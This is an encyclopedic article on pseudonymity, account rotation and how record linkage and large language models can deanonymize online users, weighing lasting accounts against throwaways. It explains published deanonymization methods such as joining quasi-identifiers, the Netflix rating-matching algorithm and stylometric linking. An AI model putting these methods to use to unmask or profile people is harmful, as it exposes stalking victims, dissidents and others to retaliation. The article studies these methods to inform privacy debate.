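# Pseudonymity, account rotation and AI profiling of online users

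## Pseudonyms, profiles and what it means to link accounts

Many people write on the internet under a pseudonym, a lasting name other than their legal one. A pseudonym hides the writer's identity but keeps their posts together, so a reader who works through several years of them can often learn a good deal about the person. Some users therefore practise account rotation, abandoning an account after a while and starting a new one so that no single account holds a long history. Platforms often prefer lasting accounts, which carry a reputation and which moderators can sanction. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have made it much easier to work out which accounts belong to the same person and who that person is. This has intensified an older disagreement about how people should use pseudonyms.

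### Anonymity, pseudonymity and unlinkability

People often don't distinguish between anonymity, pseudonymity and unlinkability in everyday speech. *A terminology for talking about privacy by data minimization* (Pfitzmann and Hansen, 2010) gives the usual technical definitions. A person is anonymous if an observer cannot pick them out from the anonymity set, which is the set of people who might have acted. A person is pseudonymous if they use an identifier other than their real name. Two items, such as posts or accounts, are unlinkable if an observer cannot tell well enough whether they are related. Pseudonymity therefore describes only which label someone uses, so a pen name is still a pseudonym even if every reader can match it to its author.

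Anonymity and unlinkability are always relative to a particular observer. Pfitzmann and Hansen call this observer the attacker, without implying any ethical or legal judgement. They assume that attackers do not forget, so a person's anonymity towards a given attacker can normally shrink but not grow.

Ines, an invented user, is a veterinary nurse who keeps bees. She uses her main account, which is six years old, to write about her city, her work and her hives. She also has an alternate account for a forum about debt. If she used it to applaud her own arguments or to vote twice, it would be a sockpuppet, an alternate account used to deceive. She opens a throwaway account to ask about a medical test and never logs in to it again. Eventually she tires of the trail of posts she has left and rotates her main account, which means she abandons it and starts another under a new name. She goes on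 writing about much the same things there.

Pfitzmann and Hansen order pseudonyms by how widely their holders use them, from a "person pseudonym" used in many contexts, through a "role pseudonym" used for one role, to a "transaction pseudonym" used once. Ines's main, alternate and throwaway accounts roughly fit these types, and they become harder to link in that order. Rotation doesn't fit neatly into this scheme, because it limits how long a name is used rather than which topics it covers. A narrow pseudonym can also turn into a person pseudonym as its holder uses it for more activities, as would happen if Ines began to mention bees on the debt forum. In *Privacy Considerations for Internet Protocols*, Cooper, Tschofenig and colleagues (2013) similarly advise engineers that pseudonymity gets stronger when less personal data is attached to the name, when its holder uses it less often and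 in fewer contexts, and when new actions more often get new, independently chosen names.

This does not apply directly to forums, because for most of their document Pfitzmann and Hansen assume that the attacker learns nothing from the content of messages. They drop that assumption as unrealistic near the end. Ines's new account has a new name, but she still posts about the same bees, which could link it to her old one.

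An account can carry proof of facts about its holder without being linkable to the holder's other accounts. Pfitzmann and Hansen point to work by the cryptographer David Chaum on transferring a proven attribute from one pseudonym to another without revealing that both have the same holder. An unlinkable credential, in this sense, is a cryptographic proof of some fact about the holder, such as being a unique person, that does not reveal who the holder is or allow separate uses to be connected.

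### Linking, naming, and who might try

Linking means concluding that two accounts or texts belong to the same person, whether or not anyone knows who that is. A reader might be sure that Ines wrote the posts on both her throwaway and her main account without knowing her name. Deanonymization means tying a pseudonymous account to a real, named person. Once one account in a linked group is tied to a name, all of them are. Profiling means gathering scattered facts about one person into a single record, and it helps with both linking and deanonymization.

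The search can also run in different directions. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, test matching from an account to a name, from a known name to a hidden account, and from one account to another. Which of these matters depends on who is looking:

- Another user, perhaps one who has lost an argument, has the account and wants a name to publish.
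- An employer has the names already, knows everyone's shifts and job titles, and wants to know which of its staff wrote a post.
- A stalker or former partner also starts from a name, and may recognise a remark about a burst pipe that would mean nothing to a stranger.
- A company may want to join forum posts to its customer records for advertising. Fraudsters can use the same kind of profile to tailor a scam.
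- A platform may want to know whether a user it has banned is back.
- A state may be looking for dissidents, journalists or activists, or for suspects in a crime.

These adversaries see different things. The public sees the text of posts, the name above them, and usually the time of posting. The platform also sees the IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection), details of the device, and often an email address. Cooper and colleagues point out that when someone keeps using the same device identifier or email address, the recipient can connect all of those communications over time. If Ines opens her new account on her old phone with her old email address, she has hidden the connection from other readers but not from the platform. These records can also mislead, because several people may share one IP address, and a penalty aimed at the address then falls on all of them.

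A state can try to compel a platform to hand over its records. Whittaker (2026), in *Reddit resisted giving users' personal data to the U.S. government*, reports that in the first half of 2026 Reddit pushed back on four grand jury subpoenas concerning posts about ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. *Lawsuit Alleges Sprawling Federal Grand Jury Investigation into Anonymous ICE Critics Online* (2026), a press release from the American Civil Liberties Union, describes a class action by four users after similar subpoenas went to Bluesky, X and Meta. Keeping public accounts well separated does not protect a user from such a demand if the platform complies.

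### Why harmless facts identify

Suppose that Ines's city has one million residents, that one in 1,000 is a veterinary nurse, and that one in 1,000 keeps bees. Her occupation alone leaves 1,000 people. If the two traits are independent, meaning that bees are exactly as popular among veterinary nurses as among everybody else, then one in 1,000 of those nurses keeps them:

1,000,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1

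Ines would tell a stranger either fact, but together they fit only about one resident on average. Given that Ines exists, the expected number of other residents like her is about one, and the chance that she is the only one is roughly 37%. A third fact that one resident in 20 shares, such as her district, cuts the expected number of others to 0.05 and raises that chance to about 95%. This is why a long posting history matters so much. The gain in identifying power from examining many posts by one author together is called aggregation.

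People often do this sum in bits, where each bit halves the number of people who remain. A trait shared by one person in 1,000 is worth about 10 bits, and singling out one resident in a million takes about 20. Cook, in *Bits of information in age, birthday, and birthdate*, estimates that a US postcode (ZIP code), sex and full date of birth add up to 29.7 bits. The US population is between 2²⁸ and 2²⁹, so in theory that is enough to single out any resident.

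Traits are rarely independent, however. People who look after animals for a living may well like keeping them at home. If one veterinary nurse in 50 has hives, then 20 residents fit the description, but a searcher who multiplied the two rates would be confident of a single match. Dependence can also make a combination rare when neither part is. Sweeney (2000), in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, gives the example of an Illinois postcode where only two Black women lived, according to the 1990 census. She concludes that you cannot in general predict how common a combination is from how common its parts are. You have to look at the combinations in the actual population, which someone reading forum posts usually cannot do.

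### Two early demonstrations

Sweeney, a computer scientist then at Carnegie Mellon University, was studying medical records. Most US states collected data on hospital visits, and many gave them to researchers or sold them to industry. The records left out names but often included postcode, date of birth and sex. For twenty dollars she bought the voter list of Cambridge, Massachusetts, which had the same three fields next to each voter's name and address, so anybody with both files could join them. Cambridge had five postcodes, so with two sexes and a century of birthdays there were 365,000 possible combinations for only 54,805 voters.

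Using summary figures from the 1990 census, she estimated that the three fields were likely to be unique for 87% of the US population, or 216 million people out of 248 million. The share fell to 53% when she replaced the postcode with the town, and to 18% when she used the county. Golle, in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, repeated the postcode calculation on the 2000 census and got 63%. The famous 87% figure may therefore be too high, but both estimates are still a clear majority of the population.

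The next demonstration used no demographic facts. In 2006 the film rental company Netflix published about 100 million ratings by 480,189 subscribers, without names, for a contest to improve its recommendations. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, asked how much someone would need to know about a subscriber to find their record. Their algorithm compared a few known ratings and dates with every record in the file. It gave more weight to films that few people had rated, because a match on an obscure film narrows the candidates more than a match on a blockbuster. It accepted the best-scoring record only if its score beat the runner-up's by more than 1.5 standard deviations of the scores.

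Two ratings, with dates correct to within three days, were enough to single out 68% of records. Eight ratings were enough to single out 99%, even if two of them were entirely wrong and the dates were off by up to two weeks. These results had to come from running the algorithm on the data, because the audiences of different films overlap and one cannot simply multiply together the information from each film.

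Narayanan and Shmatikov then searched the Netflix file for a few dozen users of the Internet Movie Database (IMDb), a public site where many people rate films under their own names. They found matches for two users, at 28 and 15 standard deviations from the next candidate, while nearly all the others scored no more than 2. They had no outside way to confirm the two matches, and present them as a proof of concept rather than an estimate of the share of IMDb users who could be found. They also concluded that if a subscriber whose record has been exposed opens a new account under another name, anything distinctive she says there about films she rated on Netflix can lead back to her.

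The method needed structured data. Both sources were effectively tables, with a title, a rating and a date in known places, so the algorithm could compare them directly. With a forum comment such as "saw the lighthouse one with my brother last night, hated it", somebody first has to work out which film it was, when the writer saw it and what they thought of it, and then do the same for thousands of other comments. Wen and Li (2026) note in *AGENTDOXX* that the classic attacks took substantial manual effort and engineering specific to each dataset. Lermen and colleagues likewise explain that pseudonymous accounts stayed largely untouched because skilled investigators saved such work for high-value targets. This protection is called practical obscurity, meaning that the information is public but finding and joining the pieces takes too much work. Researchers have since tried to link accounts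 through ordinary prose, using stylometry, the measurement of writing style, and language models that compare what people say. The comparison often relies on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for similar texts.

### How to count right and wrong guesses

A linking method searches a candidate pool, the set of accounts or people it considers as possible matches, and either returns a guess or abstains. Linking gets much harder as the pool grows. A random guess is right half the time with two candidates but almost never with 10,000. An employer who suspects one of 40 colleagues therefore has a much easier task than a stranger searching all of Reddit.

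Suppose that a method takes 1,000 abandoned accounts and looks in a pool of newer accounts for the one to which each owner moved. In 800 cases the new account is in the pool, and in 200 cases there is none to find. The counts might be these:

| | New account in the pool | No new account | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right guess | 450 | 0 | 450 |
| Wrong guess | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| No guess | 320 | 180 | 500 |
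| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of guesses that are right, here 450 out of 500, or 90%. Recall is the share of findable matches that the method gets right, here 450 out of 800, or 56%. Most methods attach a confidence score to each guess, and requiring a higher score generally raises precision but lowers recall. Researchers therefore tend to report the two together. For example, "recall at 90% precision" is the recall when nine guesses in ten are right.

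Precision also depends on how many matches there are to find. Keep the method exactly as it is, but let only 80 of the 1,000 owners have a new account in the pool. At the same rates it finds 45 of them, gets 3 wrong, and makes 92 wrong guesses about the 920 owners who have none. Recall is still 56%, but precision has dropped to 45 out of 140, or 32%. Lermen and colleagues write the relation as

precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + π·FMR + (1 − π)·FPIR)

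where π is the share of accounts that have a match, TPR is the recall, FMR is the share of matchable accounts that get a wrong guess, and FPIR is the share of unmatchable accounts that get any guess at all. A precision figure from an experiment in which every account has a match will thus be too flattering for a search in which most have none.

Definitions vary somewhat between papers. Wen and Li had models try to name the people behind 822 synthetic interviews based on real individuals. They let a model propose several names for one interview and count precision over the names it marked as high-confidence, so their percentages are not exactly comparable with those of a method that gives one answer or none. A missed match leaves a pseudonymous user hidden, while a wrong match attributes somebody's posts to a bystander, which Cooper and colleagues call misattribution.

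### The dispute

Some people favour keeping one lasting account because they think others can trust pseudonymous users, and hold them accountable, only while a pseudonym's history stays attached to it. Others favour changing accounts because they think this history exposes people and that splitting it up still limits what an adversary can gather. The two sides disagree about how well linking now works, whether changing accounts still prevents it, how often it identifies the wrong person, which defences work, and whether platforms can enforce their rules without linkable accounts.

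## The case for keeping one lasting account

People who favour lasting accounts generally object to names that are easy to replace, not to pseudonyms themselves. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) makes this argument most precisely. It starts with two cases from online support groups. In the first, a woman won the sympathy of an eating-disorder chat group with false stories about her illness and an abusive boyfriend. When the members found out and drove her away, she joined a group for survivors of sexual abuse, then another, and eventually claimed to be dying of AIDS. In the second, somebody who called herself Kim and said she was 15 deceived a group of about 400 parents of premature babies for months. Afterwards many parents stopped posting, the rest agreed to let a coordinator check that they were parents, and the suspicion put off some newcomers.

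### The repeated game

Friedman and Resnick model a community as a large group of players who meet in random pairs, round after round. Suppose that Ines, the beekeeper, swaps hive equipment by post with strangers on a forum. In each round she and her partner can either send what they promised or cheat. The payoffs are as follows, with Ines's first:

| | Partner sends | Partner cheats |
|---|---|---|
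| Ines sends | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| Ines cheats | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever her partner does, Ines gets 1 more by cheating, yet both do better if both send than if both cheat. After each round, a fraction α of the players leave for good and the same number of new ones arrive. Everyone can see the full history of every name, but not who holds the name. The average payoff per player per round is 1 if everyone always cooperates and 0 if everyone always cheats.

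If nobody can change names, a mild rule is enough to keep people honest. Each player cooperates with everyone except a player who broke the rule in the last round, and cheats that player once. Suppose one player in ten leaves each round (α = 0.1), and Ines gains 1 by cheating today. If she is still there in the next round, her partner cheats her and she loses 2. She has a 90% chance of still being there, so her expected loss is 1.8, which is more than she gains by cheating.

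Now suppose players can change names for free. Ines cheats, collects her payoff of 2, drops the name and returns as a newcomer. Under the rule, everyone cooperates with newcomers, so she avoids the penalty. Every player can do this in every round.

### Paying dues

The community can restore the penalty by making it unpleasant to be new. In the convention that Friedman and Resnick call "paying your dues", veterans cooperate with veterans and newcomers cooperate with everybody, but veterans sometimes cheat newcomers. A public random signal settles whether newcomers owe dues in a given round, so that the community charges no more than it needs to. In a large community where mistakes are very rare, the necessary share of rounds is

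1 / ((1 − α)(2 − α)) = 1 / (0.9 × 1.9) ≈ 0.585

Suppose Ines, a veteran, considers cheating another veteran. She would gain 1 now but have to come back under a new name. In a round with dues, she would then have a 90% chance of meeting a veteran, who would cheat her and leave her with −1 instead of 1. She would have a 10% chance of meeting another newcomer and getting 1, instead of the 2 she could have got by cheating that newcomer as a veteran. Her average loss in such a round is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.9. Allowing for the chance that she leaves first and the chance that no dues apply, the expected penalty is 0.9 × 0.585 × 1.9, or almost exactly 1, which cancels her gain.

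Under this convention, a newcomer averages about −0.05 in the first round, while a veteran averages about 1.06. The average over all players is 1 − α/(2 − α), here about 0.95, which Friedman and Resnick describe as "quite a lot, but not complete cooperation". The loss is smaller when turnover is low. If one player in a hundred leaves each round, the average is 0.995.

In practice, newcomers' dues are often milder than being cheated outright. Friedman and Resnick mention that an eBay seller might wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear but ship to an established buyer at once. When people traded cards for the game Magic, the partner without a reputation had to send first.

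### Why nothing does much better

It would be kinder to trust newcomers and deter cheats some other way, but punishing the whole community for one person's cheating works badly once people make mistakes. Suppose players threaten to stop cooperating with everybody as soon as anybody cheats. In theory everyone would cooperate, because a cheat couldn't escape the punishment by taking a new name. But one malicious member, or one honest member who pressed the wrong key, would end cooperation for good. When Friedman and Resnick add a small chance of such mistakes to the model, the average payoff under this threat drops to 0. A temporary shutdown doesn't solve the problem, because in a large community somebody makes a mistake in almost every round. Charging dues only after a round in which someone cheated helps little for the same reason.

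They then prove that no equilibrium can beat 1 − α/(2 − α) by more than a negligible amount if α is below 0.3, the community is large and mistakes are rare. An equilibrium is a set of strategies that gives no player a reason to depart from their own. The proof starts from the fact that veterans must expect to do better than newcomers on average, by enough that nobody wants to cheat and start again. The community can't create this gap by reacting to individual cheaters, because one more case barely changes the total in a large group and a cheater's new name looks like any other. The least wasteful way to create the gap is for veterans to cheat newcomers. The newcomer loses 2 but the veteran gains 1, so the community loses only 1. Having newcomers play for small stakes among themselves wastes more.

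So the dues deter cheating, and they don't depend on a belief that most newcomers are cheats. In the equilibrium, nobody cheats veterans on purpose and nearly all newcomers really are new, but veterans still have to treat newcomers badly because people would otherwise gain by cheating.

The same dues apply to an honest user who rotates her account. With the numbers above, each change of name lowers her payoff by about 1.1, slightly more than she gains from a full round of cooperation. That loss is real but manageable for somebody who rotates rarely. The model leaves out any drawbacks of keeping a name, such as the risk that a long history exposes its holder. It therefore shows the harm that free name changes do to a community, but not whether Ines would be better off with one account. Friedman and Resnick also assume that everyone sees an accurate history, although they note that eBay users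 seemed reluctant to leave bad feedback in case they got some in return. They acknowledge that a support forum is not a pure prisoner's dilemma.

A community could charge money for names instead. Friedman and Resnick show why this works badly when some members are much richer than others. In their example, α is 0.1 and money matters a hundred times less to rich members than to poor ones. To cancel a rich member's gain of 1 from cheating, the fee has to be about 111, because 0.9 × 0.01 × 111 ≈ 1. A poor member's expected stay is worth at most 10, so poor members would not join.

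### Knowing who is talking

Some communities want lasting names for social reasons that have little to do with cheating. In May 2026, the guidelines of Hacker News, a discussion site run by the start-up investor Y Combinator, read: "Throwaway accounts are ok for sensitive information, but please don't create accounts routinely." The stated reason is that the site is a community, in which "users should have an identity that others can relate to".

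In this view, conversation depends on memory. A regular reader who sees Ines's name above a comment about bee diseases may remember that she keeps hives, was right about mites last year, and gets short-tempered about pesticides. If she changes accounts every few months, readers have to get to know her again each time, however well she behaves. The guideline doesn't require a legal name and allows a throwaway account for a sensitive subject, but it discourages routinely creating accounts, which is close to the definition of account rotation.

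### Claims that nobody can check

A name with a history can also help readers decide whether to believe a report. *The ethics of posting*, an essay on the effective altruism movement's forum, makes this argument against "burner" (throwaway) accounts. Its pseudonymous author does not object to using them for abstract arguments, which readers can judge on their merits. For example, mathematicians accepted a combinatorics proof from the message board 4chan and published it, crediting an anonymous poster.

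Reports about what people did are harder to judge. Suppose somebody writes under her real name that an organisation refused her a job because she had the wrong friends. People close to the organisation can find out whether she applied and who her friends are. A writer who wants to stay hidden has to leave such details out, even if the story is true. Someone who has used the same pseudonym for six years has to leave them out too, which weakens this argument for lasting pseudonyms. A lasting pseudonym mainly gives its holder something to lose if the story proves false.

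The essay's other arguments apply more directly to throwaways. One person can use several accounts to pose as independent witnesses. If each independent witness doubled the odds that an accusation was true, five would multiply the odds by 32. Five posts by one person should only double the odds, but readers usually can't tell that one person wrote them all. The essay cites two people whom the community had caught using sockpuppets this way. The author suspects that sockpuppets accounted for a large part of a recent wave of accusations, possibly most of it, but has no count to support this. The essay also objects that an anonymous accuser risks nothing while putting someone else's reputation at risk. It advises accusers who won't use an established name to go through a trusted third party, and readers to treat an anonymous accusation as at most a reason to investigate.

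Several commenters replied that people who fear retaliation would then say nothing. One pointed out that a single anonymous accusation can prompt others to come forward after each had seen something odd and thought it was a one-off. The author asked for examples and said that private reports to trusted people had a much better record. Another commenter described a man who lost his place in the community only after anonymous testimony appeared in public. The author had no objection to that kind of testimony, replying that insiders, including the author, had known who wrote it.

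Both sides argued from a few remembered cases, so we can't tell from their exchange how often anonymous accusations succeed. But the author's answer narrows the claim considerably, because if it is enough for some credible person to know who the accuser is, the public doesn't need to be able to connect the accusation to the accuser's other posts.

### What platforms now ask for

Platforms have their own reasons for wanting people to use accounts. On 29 October 2026 Reddit announced that it would become a "primarily logged-in" site. Fischer (2026), in *Reddit moves to logged-in experience as AI eats search*, reports that Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, wanted to improve the service, sell better-targeted advertising and stop bots from copying the site's data. Logged-in users also spend more time on the site. The company also told shareholders in a letter that logins would help it adapt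 to new regulations.

Oberoi (2026) reports in *Reddit is coming for logged-out browsing, and users aren't having it* that 76.8 million of Reddit's 130.3 million average daily visitors in the third quarter, or 59%, were not logged in. Some of them may not have to log in, because the homepage will stay open and people who arrive from a search engine or a shared link will still see the page they came for. Reddit had not yet decided what else to leave open, and planned to run tests outside the US first.

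Reddit's stated reasons for the plan don't include the idea that lasting reputations make people behave better. Users already needed an account to comment or vote, so the plan mostly affects people who only read. It gives Reddit more information about what each account holder reads, but it doesn't require anyone to keep the same account. Ines could still log in with an account she opened that morning. Reddit is also relaunching an incognito mode in its app, which lets people browse without affecting their account but doesn't let them comment.

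Checks that a user is human are a separate demand. In March 2026, as AI agents made spam harder to control, Reddit announced that it would ask some accounts to verify that a human was behind them, according to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*. Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements* (2026) quotes Reddit's CEO, Steve Huffman, as saying the aim was to confirm "a person behind the account, not who that person is". The options Reddit was considering included passkeys (login keys stored on a user's device), biometric checks and government ID. Huffman promised that no such system would reveal a user's identity to Reddit, or their username and activity to the company doing the check, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity*.

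Age-check laws can push platforms further towards checking users' legal identity. Slashdot reports that Reddit might have to use government ID in the UK, Australia and some US states, though the company would rather not. A platform that must keep children out needs to know only whether each user is old enough, but the document that proves this usually also shows a name and full date of birth. The user's privacy therefore depends on who sees the document and what they keep.

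People often run these demands together, although they establish different things:

| Demand | What it establishes | Does it stop a banned user from returning? |
|---|---|---|
| Login | Some account is in use | No, if the user can register again |
| Lasting pseudonym | The same holder wrote the earlier posts | Only if the user can't replace the name |
| Human check | A person is behind the account | Only if it also detects people who have passed before |
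| Age check | The holder is old enough | No |
| Verified legal name | Who the holder is | Yes, if the platform checks new accounts against those it has banned |

Friedman and Resnick's argument supports lasting pseudonyms, but not a requirement to use legal names. Their result depends on people being unable to replace a name that has a bad reputation with a new one, and legal names are only one way to prevent this. They reject a general ban on anonymity, partly because support forums for people with AIDS could not work without it, and propose a cryptographic certificate that would give each person one pseudonym per community. *Online masquerade*, an article on free speech and pseudonyms, takes a similar middle position. It argues that unacceptable speech has minor consequences for the speaker everywhere under full anonymity and serious ones everywhere under full identification, while pseudonyms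 allow some accountability.

Friedman and Resnick's argument still allows people to use different names in different parts of the internet. They point out that when someone uses a name in more places, readers have more history to judge by and a bad reputation follows its owner further. But widely used names are also easier to link, so Friedman and Resnick expect people to want less widely used names for sensitive subjects, such as those discussed in an Alcoholics Anonymous group.

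### People with good reasons to start afresh

The main objection is that suspicion of newcomers also falls on people who have done nothing wrong. A woman who opens a new account because her former partner found her old one looks just like a troll returning from a ban, and she can't explain the difference without revealing who she is. Friedman and Resnick accept the objection, and the "social cost" in their title refers to this mistreatment of innocent newcomers. They reply that free name changes cause the problem, and that a community that trusted all newcomers would soon reward cheats.

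Defenders of lasting accounts can add that moderators can make exceptions. Hacker News moderator dang explained that the site gives random names to accounts whose owners ask for anonymity. If a user is worried only about comments in one thread, moderators can move those comments to a random username and let the user keep the main account. MetaFilter, another discussion site, generally lets people close an account and open a new one without telling other users who they were. It also allows second accounts for occasional sensitive questions, and may give a banned user a "Brand New Day" account if the old problems don't come back.

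These arrangements resolve much of the objection for someone who has one secret or needs one fresh start. They help less if the person also wants to hide from the site itself, because a moderator who moves her comments knows which account they came from. They also do little for someone who rotates accounts regularly. MetaFilter describes its account switch as a courtesy for people who feel strongly that their old name is no longer acceptable, and warns users not to abuse it.

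## The case for changing accounts

The case for changing accounts starts from a worry about what a stranger could learn by reading everything a person has written under one name. Moderators can make an exception for someone who knows which of her posts could hurt her, but in this view, a long history can be sensitive even if no single post is, and the safest time to break it up is before anyone has copied it.

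### Who uses throwaway and alternate accounts

Most of the research is about throwaway accounts, because their owners often identify them as throwaways. Someone asking about a miscarriage, for example, may put "throwaway" in her username or explain that this isn't her usual account. Researchers have no such label to search for when someone quietly replaces her main account.

Alex Leavitt's 2015 study of Reddit observed where throwaway accounts appear and built a model to predict their use. It suggested that women were much more likely than men to adopt temporary identities, and that people's use of throwaways depended on how anonymous they felt. Reagle (2023), in *Even pseudonyms and throwaways delete their Reddit posts*, cites Leavitt's finding that only 40.8% of posts that described their account as a throwaway came from an account with that word in its name. Researchers who search only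 usernames will miss many throwaways.

People seem to use throwaway accounts more for stigmatised subjects. Pavalanathan and De Choudhury (2015), in *Identity Management and Mental Health Discourse in Social Media*, compared posts made on Reddit's mental health forums between November 2013 and March 2014 with posts from 25 forums on other subjects. They looked for throwaways by username, then read the remaining posts that mentioned the word "throwaway". Throwaways wrote 2,552 of the 32,509 mental health posts (7.85%) and 299 of the 21,842 others (1.37%). On the mental health forums, throwaway posts were also more negative and less inhibited than posts from regular accounts, and some revealed a risk of self-harm. This doesn't prove that throwaways make people more candid, because people in the worst trouble may be the most likely to open one.

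Drexel University's *Survivors of Sexual Abuse Find Support In Online 'Anonymity'* summarises research by Nazanin Andalibi and colleagues, which suggests that the extra separation a throwaway account provides makes some survivors of sexual abuse willing to disclose it for the first time. Many of them ask for help when they do.

Parents use throwaways to discuss subjects such as divorce, custody and postnatal depression. The University of Michigan's *'Throwaway' social profiles may have a place on some platforms* (2019) describes a study by Tawfiq Ammari and colleagues of three Reddit parenting forums over ten years. They found 1,460 self-declared throwaways and 10,632 comments posted from them, about seven per account. Many lasted a day or a few days, although the average was 39 days. Comments from throwaways were more likely to get a response than comments from permanent accounts, and the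 responses were longer and got more favourable votes.

That is a warmer welcome than newcomers get in Friedman and Resnick's model, perhaps because parents who ask for advice usually have little to gain by lying. "Kim", who deceived parents of premature babies, was an exception.

Gay and transgender people are often most concerned with keeping audiences apart. Triggs, Møller and Neumayer (2019), in *Context collapse and anonymity among queer Reddit users*, interviewed 19 people recruited mostly through LGBTQ forums. A young trans woman in Denmark used a separate account for trans forums before she was fully open at work, so that nothing related to those forums would appear on her screen while she browsed in public. An 18-year-old American who had not come out at school used Reddit to write about his double life. Even separate accounts weren't safe enough for a gay man from the Middle East,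 who stopped using Reddit whenever he was in his home country.

Acquaintances can be a problem even for people with less at stake. Shelton, Lo and Nardi (2015), in *Online Media Forums as Separate Social Lives*, interviewed 24 Reddit users, over a third of whom kept several accounts for different audiences. Three had worked out an acquaintance's username, and two of them had recognised people they knew on a forum for nude self-portraits. Another interviewee was indignant ("You went through my history? Why?") when somebody mentioned an old post.

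Of these studies, *The Many Facets of Me*, by Wohn, Yuan and Siri, comes closest to covering rotation. It is based on interviews with 21 US users, mostly students, who had between two and 20 accounts each. One had opened his first alternate account because he wasn't ready to come out, and used another to criticise the university that employed him. Some interviewees had moved from an old account to a new one, sometimes because they wanted one that better represented them, but they usually left the old one in place. So there is good evidence that people separate their accounts to protect themselves, but little on how many rotate their main account for that reason.

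### How harmless posts add up

Pavalanathan and De Choudhury call regular Reddit accounts "identified", even though they don't use real names, because years of posts may reveal a lot about the owner's life. Such histories are common. *Posting Patterns of Members of Parental Subreddits* (2025) covers people who had posted in at least one of 55 parenting forums. Many had kept their accounts active for more than a year, some for up to 13 years, and they also posted about many other subjects.

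Over ten years, Ines might mention that her surgery closes early on Wednesdays, that roadworks have blocked her street, that her brother is getting married in May, and that she can't stand the mayor. Each remark seems harmless alone, but a stranger who combined them could identify her employer, district, family and politics.

Her readers change too. She wrote about mites for other beekeepers, but ten years later a new employer, a former partner or a less tolerant government might read the same posts. She can't write with those readers in mind. Wohn and colleagues interviewed a man who had posted against abortion. Somebody later searched his history and brought up those posts in a thread that had nothing to do with politics, to persuade others not to listen to him. He then opened a separate account for politics.

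New software can have a similar effect even when nobody intends harm. Shelton and colleagues cite danah boyd's account of Facebook's News Feed, which made old posts much more visible. The change upset many users, who had assumed those posts would fade from view.

Changing accounts regularly limits how much any one discovery exposes. Suppose Ines posts for ten years and, in the fifth, uploads a photograph of a beehive with her surname on it. Anyone who notices can link her name to all ten years of posts if she has kept one account, but only to that year's posts if she opens a new account every January.

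This works only if her old and new accounts stay unlinked. Suppose that somebody who has found one of her accounts can find the next or the previous one with probability q, and carries on in each direction until a link fails. If the links are independent, the expected number of years exposed is

1 + (q + q² + q³ + q⁴) + (q + q² + q³ + q⁴ + q⁵)

where the first bracket covers the four earlier accounts and the second covers the five later ones. The result is about 1.2 years if q is 10%, 2.9 years if it is 50%, and 7.8 years if it is 90%. A searcher who could also compare accounts that aren't next to each other would find more.

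Rotation also separates some facts better than others. The wedding and the roadworks may end up in different accounts, so a reader of one account won't learn about both. But Ines writes about her job and her bees every year, so each new account will soon mention both, and together they nearly single her out in her city. To keep them apart, she would need separate accounts for separate subjects.

jefftk (2022), in *Privacy Tradeoffs*, doubts that people can count on staying unlinked, because a pseudonym that protects someone today may not protect them from better tools later. He adds that for most threats, hiding completely is worth much more than twice as much as hiding halfway, so partial measures may not repay the effort. He has largely given up on privacy and tries to act in ways he would be comfortable defending if they became public. A commenter, Viliam, replied that deniability still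 has some value. Even if a tool gave a 98% probability that an embarrassing account was his, an employer might hesitate to fire him if he denied it. That may be true of an employer who fears a lawsuit, but a stalker doesn't need to prove anything. And jefftk's approach, which he says isn't for everyone, is of little use to somebody who would be in danger if the truth came out.

### Why deleting posts isn't enough

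Ines could instead keep one account and delete her old posts. Reagle collected posts from March 2022 on three popular Reddit advice forums and checked them that August. Users had deleted between 43% and 54% of them. His tracking of later posts suggests that most of these deletions happened within the first day or week. Users deleted about 32% of posts on forums about subjects such as addiction and depression, and about 20% on technology forums. Of the 30 people he interviewed who had deleted posts, ten gave fear of exposure as a motive, and nine said they had got their answer or solved the problem.

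By the time a user deletes a post, it may already have been copied. On r/AmItheAsshole, a forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, a bot immediately copied every post into a comment, which stayed up if the author deleted the original. Outside Reddit, an archive called Pushshift collected posts in real time, and at one point its backlog of removal requests was more than a year long. Other sites used the archive to restore deleted posts. One of them, Unddit, let readers see these posts by changing two letters in the address of a Reddit page.

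The bot's copy at least left out the author's name, so readers couldn't click on it to reach his profile, as one interviewee told Reagle. But an archive that stores the username with the post links the post to everything else the author wrote under that name, no matter what the author later deletes. A user who opens a separate account before posting avoids this problem, because every copy then carries a name linked to little else.

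That is close to what Reagle's interviewees wanted. Of the 23 who expressed a view on surviving copies, 16 were unconcerned, often because they thought nobody could trace the copies to them, and none was highly concerned. However, only about 7% of the people he contacted replied, and those most afraid of exposure may have been the least willing to answer a stranger's questions about a deleted post.

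Hacker News gives its users less freedom to delete. In 2022 somebody published a tool that compared writing styles and listed the accounts most similar to any username. The user who started the thread *What are the implications of Hacker News alt accounts being revealed?* complained that people couldn't delete their old accounts or comments, and wrote that exposure could be anything from unimportant to "a real problem" for those who had assumed they were anonymous. Another user asked how a site with no way to close an account could comply with European data protection law. The moderators' practice of moving sensitive comments to a random username helps, but it can't change copies that other people have already saved.

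Users disagreed about whether the tool did harm. One compared its creator to someone who punches people to show them that they should learn kung fu. Others replied that capable adversaries could already do this kind of analysis, and that the tool only made the danger visible. When a user asked how to resist it, someone suggested making only a few posts from each account. Another user pointed out that the tool needed 10,000 characters from an account, which few throwaways would have. A third complained that the site made this approach harder, because a downvote on a new account's first post might lock it for hours, and people then had to post a lot to build up a good score, which is what they were trying to avoid.

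### The disputes over real names

People made many of these arguments when Google and Facebook tried to enforce real names. Google launched its social network Google+ in June 2011 and soon began suspending accounts whose names it thought were false. Critics objected that the policy endangered victims of stalking, political dissidents and gay and transgender people who weren't out. It also shut out people with unusual legal names and writers long known by a pseudonym. Google began to accept some established pseudonyms in January 2012. In July 2014 it dropped its restrictions on names and apologised.

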